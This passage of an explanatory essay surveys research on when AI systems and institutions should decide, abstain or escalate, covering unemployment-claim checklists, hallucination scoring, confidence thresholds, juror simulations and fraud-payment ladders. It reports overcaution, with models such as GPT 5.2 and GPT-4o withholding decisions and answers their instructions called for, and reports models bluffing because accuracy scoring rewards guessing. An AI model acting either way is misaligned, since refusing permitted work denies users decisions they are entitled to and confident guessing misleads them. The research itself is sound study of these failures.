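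*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper in the same line of research, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would consider several rival explanations, since ignoring some of them can make a prediction both wrong and overconfident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further, with a predictor that can answer "True", "False" or, when the probability is not close enough to 0 or 1, "Unknown". A separate safeguard withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much.

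These features do not solve the problem of the second file. The "Unknown" answer depends only on the probability, so if 90% counts as close enough to certainty, the predictor will treat both claimants alike. The 2026 paper explicitly leaves out harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, deal with ignorance more directly. Many systems that defer to experts compare the system's past success rate with the expert's, which gives little guidance in a situation unlike any the system has met. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a very large loss. After many good rewards, it expects more of the same in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar situation it cannot rule out the loss, and if its expected reward falls below a fixed level, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

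For instance, if the possible loss is 99, the handover level is −1, and the agent would otherwise earn the maximum reward of 1, a 2% chance of a permanent loss is enough to trigger a handover. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent needs its mentors less and less often, yet eventually does about as well as the best of them almost all the time. However, the proof concerns an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, and it assumes that a safe mentor is always available. The agent also hands over without identifying what it needs to know.

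### Missing facts in unemployment claims

In 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to a design that gave the system no way to detect when it had too little information. The paper tests whether language models can detect when they have too little.

Colorado's labour department gave the researchers its staff training materials, which they used to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits. They deliberately omitted at least one fact needed for a decision from 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was "inconclusive". The other questions contained every necessary fact. Every system received the same statutes and official guidance.

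The researchers first used an ordinary prompt that asked for a clear determination. They then gave three of the systems detailed instructions, including one to withhold a decision when critical information was missing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Complete, ordinary prompt | Incomplete, ordinary prompt | Complete, with instructions | Incomplete, with instructions |
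|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | – | – |

With the ordinary prompt, the systems usually decided cases that lacked the facts needed for a proper decision. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of these incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The systems found it especially hard to notice when only one fact was missing. GPT 5.2 recognised that facts were missing in 70% of the cases that lacked four, but Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM recognised the gap in only 7% of the cases that lacked one.

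The ordinary prompt did ask for a determination, so GPT 5.2 may have failed partly because it was following the prompt. The instructions raised its score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90% but lowered its accuracy on complete ones from 85% to 68%. The model seems to have become more reluctant to decide in general, not only when evidence was missing. Asking it to reason step by step, criticise its own answer or debate with copies of itself did not help much either. With these methods and an added instruction to look for gaps, it recognised 84% to 96% of the incomplete cases but got only 50% to 74% of the complete ones right.

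The researchers' own method, SPEC, makes the model draw up a checklist before it can decide. It first retrieves the relevant passages from the statutes and guidance, then divides the work among three "agents", which are separate calls to a language model with different instructions. The first lists everything the law requires and the factors it tells adjudicators to consider, without assessing the case. For each item, the second either quotes the passage in the facts that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed and judges whether the gap is critical. The third reviews this work and can overrule it in either direction. If no critical gap remains, the system decides. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts still needed.

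A few rules keep the checklist from requiring endless proof. The system accepts any stated fact that nothing in the file contradicts. It does not treat silence as evidence that something did not happen. If the employer and the claimant disagree about a decisive fact, the system counts that as a gap.

With Sonnet 4.5, the checklist method got 89% of both complete and incomplete cases right. The fairest comparison is the same model given detailed instructions, which got 90% of complete cases and 44% of incomplete ones right. The checklist therefore doubled accuracy on incomplete cases and barely changed it on complete ones. When a single agent did all three jobs in one pass, the scores were 83% and 75% respectively, so separating the jobs also seems to help.

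The study covers only one state's law, and the researchers made cases incomplete by removing facts. Real files often contain vague or conflicting statements, and people may disagree about whether a missing fact matters. The method also needs more computing than a single prompt, and the researchers did not test it with adjudicators asking follow-up questions. Newer models have since appeared, so the percentages may no longer describe the best systems.

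The comparison also depends on how many cases are incomplete. In a 2026 study of unemployment claims by Varun Magesh and colleagues, adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. Afane and colleagues suggest that their checklist method's advantage would therefore be even larger in practice. That holds against the instructed Sonnet 4.5, whose overall accuracy would fall from 64% to about 50% if 87% of cases were incomplete. But the instructed GPT 5.2 would rise from 80% to about 87%, only two points behind the checklist, because a model that defers too readily scores well when most files are incomplete. Even the checklist method would decide about 96 of every thousand such claims too early.

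### When a gap should block a decision

The checklist is for checking whether a file contains the facts needed to apply the law, however probable it is that the claimant qualifies. The second unemployment file needs this check because the claimant's right to benefits may depend on whether her employer cut her pay, and nobody has found out. If the office denies her claim because it is 90% or even 97% likely that she does not qualify, it still cannot truthfully tell her that her pay was not cut, only that most people who write "over pay" on the form do not qualify.

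An office should therefore not decide a claim automatically when certain facts are missing, whatever the probability. The best candidates for this rule are facts that the law makes decisive and that the office can get with reasonable effort. A missing fact should not block a decision if it could not change the result. For example, if the second claimant had earned too little to qualify under any circumstances, the employer's account would be irrelevant. For less important evidence, such as a second witness to an undisputed conversation, the office can weigh the likely benefit of asking against the harm from delay.

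A rule like this, if applied strictly, could let an employer delay a claim by ignoring the office's letters. The office needs a deadline for replies and a rule for what happens after it passes. If an employer had a fair chance to reply and did not, the office could accept the claimant's account of the pay cut unless something else in the file contradicts it.

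## Whether language models can apply a threshold

Once a file is as complete as it will get, the benefits system still has to apply its threshold. Suppose it may deny a claim only when it is at least 95% sure, and must escalate the rest to a caseworker. Its scores must then be well calibrated, and it must act on them, so that a file scored at 85% goes to a caseworker. Both the scores and the decisions must also stay reliable when the files change, for instance when a factory closes and the office receives hundreds of claims unlike any it has tested.

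Researchers have mostly studied these requirements with factual questions that have known answers, where a model can abstain by replying "I don't know".

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers usually judge language models by accuracy, the share of questions they get right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages bluffing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining would. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might still rank it below an answer containing an invented fact.

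OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. Even the newer model would have scored higher by never answering, because only 46% of the answers it gave were right.

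*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With this penalty as the error-cost ratio, Kaplan's formula implies that a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

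Stating the threshold lets the same model guess freely in a quiz but answer a medical question only when it is confident enough. It also lets researchers test what the paper calls behavioral calibration by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, instead of asking it to state its confidence as a percentage. The paper acknowledges that the stated thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, since the harm from an error depends on who is using the answer and for what.

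### Models that ignored the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind, called RiskEval, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. Each prompt stated that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned zero, and a wrong answer lost a given number of points, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 across prompts. A model should answer when it is more than about 9% sure if the penalty is 0.1, and more than about 99% sure if the penalty is 100. The questions came from a set of school arithmetic problems, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

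The models abstained about as often at the highest penalties as at the lowest. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves. They asked each model how confident it was and counted the answer as an abstention if the confidence fell below the correct threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models in the comparison improved.

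Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam support only part of this conclusion. Even with the threshold applied for them, all ten models scored below zero, so a program that ignored their confidence and withheld every answer would have done better, with a score of zero. The improvement therefore shows mainly that the models had been answering far too often.

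Their stated confidence on these questions was also poor. GPT-5-mini's averaged 67%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 58 percentage points. Qwen3-Next-Think's averaged 94%. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, so a model with a true 94% chance of being right should answer. Qwen's decisions were often consistent with its stated confidence, but that confidence was wrong. An office that used a separate program to apply its threshold would have the same problem, because the program could only use the model's stated confidence.

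### When confidence does change behaviour

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, seems to find the opposite. The researchers rewrote 1,000 SimpleQA questions as multiple choice with four options. In the first round, GPT-4o had to choose one. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options, after using another 1,000 questions to correct for overconfidence.

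In the next round, GPT-4o could also abstain, and it did so on 57% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it abstained on much better than their difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention, rather than only predicting it, by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They recorded how this activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They estimated that about two-thirds of the effect came from the change in confidence itself, and most of the rest from a change in how the model turned confidence into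 a decision.

In the last round, the prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100%. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it accurately. When GPT-4o is 80% confident, it should answer at any threshold up to 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. For questions on which it is 60% confident, the same fitted formula puts that balance point at about 10%. GPT-4o was therefore withholding many answers that the instructions told it to give. Afane and colleagues saw similarly excessive caution when instructions made GPT 5.2 withhold decisions on complete unemployment files.

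Differences in design probably explain much of the conflict with RiskEval. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold itself, whereas the models in RiskEval had to work it out from a penalty. They also presented abstaining as a request for advice from an all-knowing model, which may encourage abstaining more than a score of zero does. Their questions were also easier. GPT-4o got 64% of them right, and its corrected confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. On Humanity's Last Exam, most of the models were highly confident and usually wrong.

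Kumaran and colleagues also chose models and prompts that produced abstentions. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one with which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the option. These choices are reasonable in a study of how abstention works, which needs models that abstain, but an office can't assume that a model will abstain in response to whatever instruction its staff write.

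A third experiment helps reconcile the two. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the 4,326 original SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt specified the reward for abstaining as 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These rewards create the same incentives as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the reward rose, and a small check using penalties instead of rewards gave similar results. Yet with rewards of 75% and 90%, all four models scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

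Models can therefore use confidence to decide when to abstain, and the newer ones at least abstain more when a prompt says errors are more serious. But they don't reliably apply the right threshold. GPT-4o abstained too much in one experiment, and four stronger models abstained too little in another.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The table shows accuracy for prompts that did not mention scoring, and the average score for prompts that stated a reward equivalent to a penalty of 1.

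| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score | Score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

(The models ran on default settings, so the table is not a fair ranking of them.)

The safeguard improved every score but lowered every accuracy figure. A developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would therefore leave it out, although an office concerned about errors should want it.

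### A separate selector

The model that writes an answer doesn't have to be the one that decides whether to release it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making that decision for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and averaged the results across thresholds of 65% and 85%.

When the prompt only stated the threshold, the model answered 79% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and got 43% of those answers wrong. The researchers then built a filter that applied Chow's rule to a measured confidence. They asked the model whether its own answer was true, and used 500 questions with known answers to convert how strongly it favored "True" into a probability. The filter released the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell to 20.2%, and 23.0% of the released answers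 were wrong.

The third method used a selector, a modified copy of the model that only judges answers, trained on 8,000 question-answer pairs marked right or wrong. Compared with the filter, the selector raised coverage to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers it released to 14.5%.

The averages don't show how the results differed between the two thresholds. At 65%, the filter and the selector each released about 40% of answers, but 23% of the filter's released answers were wrong, compared with 16% of the selector's. At 85%, the filter released only two of 2,000 answers. The selector released about a fifth, and 11% of those were wrong, within the 15% that the threshold allows.

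The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, where Terven and colleagues used it without recalibrating it. At the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers it released were wrong, more than twice the permitted rate. Its average score over both thresholds was −0.012, better than the filter's −0.031 but below the zero a system would get by always abstaining.

Yet the selector was still fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones on the new questions. Given one of each, it would rate the right answer higher 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the filter. However, its percentages no longer matched how often the answers were right. Recalibrating them on a sample of the new questions might have helped, but the researchers did not test this.

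Part of the problem may be the marking. A program counted an answer as wrong if it did not match a list of accepted wordings. A person checked 150 responses with ChatGPT's help and found 40 correct answers that the program had marked wrong. Correcting these raised the selector's score on the second set to about −0.004, close enough to zero that the selector may have been no worse than abstaining. The advantage on TriviaQA barely changed.

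Terven and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to abstain by rewarding good decisions, but their twelve training runs gave inconsistent results. One difficulty is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. If none of the responses is an abstention, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, and the model learns nothing from the comparison about when to abstain.

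For the benefits office, the second set of questions might be depression claims, scored by a selector that staff had calibrated on back injury claims. The selector could still rank the strongest claims above the weakest even if a score of 95% meant a probability closer to 70%. A new kind of claim should therefore count as untested until caseworkers have decided enough claims of that kind to check the percentages, however well the system has done on the old ones.

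### Models as mock jurors

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) examines how models apply a verbal standard of proof. It repeats a 2023 experiment in which people read an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial, including the jury instructions. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2,304 responses in total. On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 64%, compared with 59% for the people, but they convicted in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for the people.

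Sun and colleagues infer that the models required more proof than the people did. Average estimates alone can't establish this, because the people's estimates varied much more than the models', and a more varied group will have a larger share of estimates above a high enough threshold even if its average is lower. If both sets of estimates followed a bell curve, the conviction rates would imply a threshold of about 59% for the people and 74% for the models, so this rough check is consistent with the inference. Both figures are well below the 90% that judges give for reasonable doubt.

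The models answered nine extra questions about the case before reaching a verdict, which might have made them more cautious. But in a pilot without those questions, two of the models convicted in 26% of cases, still far below the human rate.

The experiment cannot show whether 64% was a good estimate, because the crimes were invented and there is no true answer to compare it with. But the results show that consistent verdicts can still be biased. On the same evidence, the odds of conviction were 1.6 times as high for a white defendant as for a Black one. The people in the original study had also been harsher on white defendants. Applying a threshold does not correct this bias, because the defendant's race has already altered the estimate that the juror compares with the threshold.

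Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, collected 432,000 decisions from 20 newer models, which played jurors with a range of ideological profiles. Emotional appeals by the defendant sometimes backfired because the simulated jurors took them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. Jurors were also generally harsher on defendants whose background was opposite to their own. Since the researcher assigned the profiles, this harshness may show only that models can imitate a partisan juror. Still, anyone who plans to give an AI system a character, such as "a strict fraud investigator", should check whether the character changes its decisions.

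### Right once and right every time

The most capable models in these abstention experiments date from late 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

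The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every variant in a family right on every repeat, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

These figures probably overstate how often such models fail at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the weakness may matter more to an office that works from scanned forms than to one that receives typed text. The results measure whether answers were right, not whether the newest models would abstain on questions they were likely to miss.

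Inconsistency is a particular problem when a system has to apply a threshold. If it scores a claimant at 96% on one run and 91% on the next, a threshold of 95% means her claim is denied on the first run and sent to a caseworker on the second. The office can run each file several times and escalate it if the decisions differ, which is similar to the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried. This will not catch a mistake that the system makes every time.

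### How many cases a check needs

Suppose an office wants evidence that its system makes the wrong decision less than 10% of the time. It takes a random sample of the system's decisions and has caseworkers check them. If the true error rate were e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases would be

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 10%, the chance of 29 correct decisions in a row is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. After 29 cases without an error, the office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. The number of cases rises quickly as the permitted error rate falls:

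| Required accuracy | Permitted error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

A useful shortcut for the third column is to divide 3 by the permitted error rate.

These are minimum sample sizes, and a good system can easily fail such a small test. A system that is wrong 5% of the time meets a 10% limit, but it has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 cases without an error. An office that doesn't want to reject good systems should plan for a larger sample and decide in advance how many errors to allow. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

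The sample must also include enough denials near the threshold. If the system denies claims that score above 95%, most of its denials may have scores of 99%, and an auditor who checks those will learn little about the claimants who scored just over 95%. Suppose one denial in fifty has a score between 95% and 96%. The auditor would have to go through about 2,950 denials to find 59 such files. Even a perfectly calibrated system would be wrong on about 4.5% of them, so the 59 would usually include two or three errors. Proving that a 4.5% error rate is below 5% would take several thousand files from that narrow band. A couple of hundred would usually be enough to show that it is below 10%, and most offices may be unable to show more than that.

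The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If the system misreads one hospital's forms, checking 300 files from other hospitals will not reveal the problem, and the system may make the same mistake on all 300 files in a sample from that hospital. Each kind of claim and each new version of the model needs its own sample.

At very high thresholds, the caseworkers' own mistakes limit how low an error rate the office can confirm. If they misjudge one file in a hundred, they will wrongly mark about 30 of 3,000 correct decisions as errors. The office could not then confirm an error rate of 0.1% without first having other people check the caseworkers' judgments.

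## Matching the standard to the action

Very high thresholds are so hard to verify that an organisation should set them only where a mistake would do serious damage. Legal standards already vary in this way, from reasonable suspicion for a brief police stop to proof beyond a reasonable doubt for a conviction. An AI system could likewise use a low standard for asking a question or flagging a concern, a higher one for steps that someone can undo, and the highest for actions that could cause irreversible harm.

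### An illustrative ladder for suspected fraud

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. An invoice for $20,000 arrives from a regular supplier but gives a new bank account, which could mean that a fraudster sent it. Besides simply paying, the agent has four options:

- ask the user, here the clerk who handles invoices, whether the change is expected
- pause the payment for a day while the clerk rings the supplier
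- alert an authorised reviewer, such as the finance manager, who investigates while the payment waits
- block the payment by rejecting the invoice, after which an honest supplier may cancel an urgent order.

The table uses invented costs. It assumes that asking catches 40% of frauds, pausing 80%, a reviewer 95% and blocking 99%.

| Step | Cost if the invoice is honest | Expected loss if it is fraudulent | Best choice above |
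|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $20,000 | – |
| Ask | $5 | $12,000 | 0.06% |
| Pause | $50 | $4,000 | 0.6% |
| Alert | $300 | $1,000 | 8% |
| Block | $10,000 | $200 | 92% |

Each threshold comes from comparing a step with the one above it in the table. Pausing instead of asking costs an extra $45 if the invoice is legitimate and saves $8,000 if it is fraudulent. Pausing is therefore worthwhile when the odds of fraud are above 45 to 8,000, a probability of about 0.6%.

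The thresholds rise with the severity of the step, but most of them are very different from the law's. The agent should alert the reviewer at 8%, because an hour of a manager's time costs far less than $20,000. Surveyed judges put reasonable suspicion at 42% on average, and an agent that waited for that probability would let many frauds through.

The threshold for asking is so low that the agent might ask about almost everything. The $5 cost is for a clerk who reads the question and thinks about it. If she gets fifty questions a day, she will probably start to approve them automatically. If asking then catches only 5% of frauds, it is no longer the best choice at any probability of fraud, and the agent should go straight from paying to pausing at about 0.3%. Asking is also a bad idea if the clerk may be the fraudster, since it gives her time to hide the evidence. In that case, the agent should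 go straight to the reviewer.

A pause is easy to lift, but it may do harm that can't be undone. If a day's delay would cost the company $2,000 because an offer expires at midnight, the agent should hold the payment only if fraud is at least about 17% likely, and at that probability it should also alert the reviewer. A ladder that ranks only the agent's interventions omits the routine action of paying, which is often the hardest to reverse because a fraudster can empty the account within hours.

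Blocking needs a 92% probability of fraud here mainly because alerting the reviewer is such a good alternative. Blocking costs an honest supplier and the company $9,700 more than an alert does, and saves only $800 more if the invoice is fraudulent. If the reviewer is on holiday and the agent has no way to pause, it must choose between asking and blocking, and the threshold for blocking falls to 46%. The threshold for a severe step therefore depends on both the harm it does and the milder steps available. A company that wants its agent to block payments only when nearly certain should make sure that someone answers the agent's alerts.

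### When doctors suspect child abuse

The alert closely resembles a doctor's report of suspected child abuse. In many English-speaking countries, the law requires doctors to report to the authorities when they have a "reasonable suspicion" of abuse. A low threshold makes sense because the report leads specialists to investigate and does not by itself take the child from the family.

Many doctors set a high threshold for asking anyone to investigate suspected child abuse. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania, surveyed in 2005, with 1,581 in Germany, surveyed in 2019 and 2020. German law encourages doctors to report suspected abuse but doesn't require it, and its threshold is *gewichtige Anhaltspunkte*, literally "weighty evidence". Each doctor marked on a scale from 0% to 100% how likely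 abuse would have to be to reach the threshold. In Pennsylvania, the most common answer was 50%, chosen by a quarter of the doctors, and 68.5% chose 50% or more. In Germany, the most common answer was 80%, chosen by about a fifth, and 78.2% chose 50% or more.

The same doctors gave very different answers to a second question, which asked how high abuse would have to rank on their list of possible explanations for an injury. Only 48.1% of the Americans and 63.0% of the Germans required it to be in the top three. Almost a quarter of the Americans would accept sixth place or lower. If the explanations exclude one another, the sixth most likely cannot have a probability above one in six, and any explanation with a probability above 50% must come first. Many doctors therefore said that they needed a probability of at least 50% but would also accept second to fifth place.

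It is hard to know which answer describes what doctors do. The second question may come closer, because doctors ordinarily rank explanations but do not put a percentage on suspicion. The survey did not ask about real patients, and only about 9% of the German doctors who received it replied. But the answers varied more within each country than between the two, which suggests that making reports compulsory does not give doctors a shared threshold. Experience may lower the threshold a little, since the Pennsylvania doctors with the most cases put the required probability about five percentage points lower than those with none did.

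A vague threshold also leaves room for bias. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* reviews several American studies that found it. In one, Black and Latino children with fractures were four times as likely as white children to be reported, regardless of how likely it was that abuse had caused the injury. In another, covering 18 hospital sites, doctors were twice as likely to evaluate and report minority children with head injuries, and the gap was widest among children whose estimated risk was low. A low standard would probably do the most damage in these low-risk cases, because weak evidence leaves the most to the doctor's discretion. The fraud agent could have the same problem if it alerts the reviewer more readily about suppliers with foreign names. A single alert does little harm, but a supplier who has every invoice checked may be paid late all year.

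### Rare events need strong evidence

A doctor who waits for a 50% probability may be asking for much stronger evidence than she realises. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how much:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds take the new evidence into account. If abuse explains 1% of injuries of some kind, the prior odds are 1 to 99. To bring the probability above 50%, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 99. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the ratios for other base rates and targets:

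| Base rate | Ratio for 50% | Ratio for 75% | Ratio for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 171 |
| 3% | 32 | 97 | 291 |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 891 |

Suppose that 1% of invoices with a new bank account are fraudulent. The fraud agent should pause all of them, because 1% is above the 0.6% threshold for pausing. It needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to alert the reviewer, and about 1,200 to block the payment.

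Few single clues are that strong. Suppose the sender's email address differs by one letter from the supplier's usual one, as happens with 36% of fraudulent invoices and 2% of legitimate ones. The ratio of 18 raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 15%. This is enough for an alert, even though the invoice is still probably legitimate.

The reviewer then calls the supplier on a number from the company's own records, and the supplier denies having changed banks. If a supplier would deny this in 95% of frauds and, through some mix-up, in 0.5% of honest cases, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 190. If the two clues are independent, the probability of fraud is now 97%, and the company can reject the invoice. An agent that could only pay or block would have had to decide while the probability was still 15%. The milder steps thus produce the evidence needed for the severe one, as a police stop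 can when it turns up grounds for an arrest.

### Tools that predict violence

American courts use tools to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial, and a "high risk" label can influence whether a judge detains someone. According to Pollanen, more than a million defendants a year are assessed this way. In most places, 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial, so the tools have to predict a rare event.

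At a base rate of 3%, a label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that existing tools achieve ratios of about 2 to 6. The most detailed evidence comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool, and public records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS labelled as high risk 39.6% of the defendants who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2% of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. Violent reoffending was defined broadly in these records and had a base rate of 17.3%, so 47% of the labels were right. Pollanen then applies the same ratio to the lower base rates typical before trial.

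| Base rate | 2% | 3% | 5% | 17.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "high risk" labels that are right | 8% | 12% | 18% | 47% |
| People detained per violent offence prevented | 12.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The last row is what Pollanen calls the Number Needed to Detain, which assumes that detention prevents the predicted offence. At 3%, a court that detained everyone with the label would detain about seven or eight people who would not have committed a violent offence for each one who would have.

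Developers cannot solve this by recalibrating the scores. Recalibration can change a score of 60% to a more accurate 12%, but it leaves defendants in the same order, so it does not help the tool tell dangerous people from harmless ones. It is still worth doing because a judge who sees 12% will probably draw a different conclusion from one who sees "high risk". A stricter cut-off can raise the ratio, but Pollanen calculates that a widely used modern tool would then label very few people and miss most of those who go on to commit violence. The "wall" therefore limits tools that have to find a useful number of dangerous people, but not what the evidence can show about an exceptional defendant. The percentages are also averages over everyone with the label, some of whom are much more dangerous than others.

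One objection is that judges detain the most dangerous defendants, who then cannot reoffend, so the true base rate is higher than the records show. Pollanen replies that this makes the analysis more conservative, but it does the opposite, because a higher base rate lowers the required ratio. A much better reply is that even if the base rate doubled from 3% to 6%, a label would need a ratio of about 16 to be right half the time, which is still far above 6.

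Uneven policing can make the labels less accurate for some groups. Many tools count entries on a person's record, such as earlier arrests, and people in heavily policed areas get more of them for the same behaviour. In Pollanen's invented example, two groups commit violent offences at the same 3% rate, and the tool correctly labels 62.4% of the future offenders in each. But it also wrongly labels 1.1% of the people who will not offend in the first group and 14.8% in the second, whose behaviour police record more often. As a result, a label is right 64% of the time in the first group and 11% in the second. In the Broward County data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the rate of false labels. This fits the theory, but as Pollanen acknowledges, it does not show that policing caused the difference.

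The same could happen to the fraud agent if it treats earlier alerts as evidence. A supplier it has checked often will have a longer record of alerts than an equally honest one it has ignored. The agent should count only what the checks found.

### What risk justifies detention

Pollanen compares these figures with the legal standards, taking preponderance as above 50% and clear and convincing evidence as above 75%. A label that is right 12% of the time falls far short of both. But Pollanen uses the standards only as benchmarks and does not claim that detention law requires any particular hit rate.

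That caution matters because a standard of proof and a level of risk are different things. Federal bail law requires clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably assure other people's safety. A court could be almost certain that a defendant has a 12% chance of committing a violent offence. The standard sets how sure the court must be that someone is dangerous, but not how large a risk counts as dangerous. In 2018, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson asked what probability of future crime justifies detention and found no agreed answer in the law.

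Under Kaplan's formula, detaining everyone with a label that is right 12% of the time reduces total harm only if failing to prevent a violent offence is more than about 7.5 times as bad as detaining someone needlessly. Megan Stevenson and Mayson later weighed the costs and benefits and, according to Pollanen, concluded that the threshold should be well above 50%. If so, they must think it worse to detain a harmless person than to leave a violent offence unprevented. Jellema, who considered a different kind of preventive sanction, settled on about 50%. Many people would set the threshold lower, especially if they imagine being the victim rather than the detainee.

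Pollanen also recommends that courts stop using "high risk for violence" labels to support confident decisions to detain when fewer than 20% of the labels are right, but does not derive the 20% from the harm each kind of error does. That threshold would suit someone who thinks a violent offence is four times as bad as a needless detention. A better supported proposal is to print the uncertainty on the report. For a typical tool, the judge would read that the label is right about one time in nine and that preventing one violent offence would mean detaining nine people.

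A 12% risk may still justify a milder response, such as help with housing or more frequent check-ins. The fraud agent's alerts could similarly include a note on how often alerts of that type turn out to be fraud. If only one in seven does, the finance manager should know this before she rings the supplier and accuses anyone.

### Verbal thresholds in published AI rules

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, with most of the thresholds stated in words. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, contains several phrases that work like standards of proof. Claude should usually follow a business's unexplained instruction if there is "plausibly" a legitimate reason for it, which is a very low standard. The standard is higher for instructions that could do more harm, because the business then gets less "benefit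 of the doubt".

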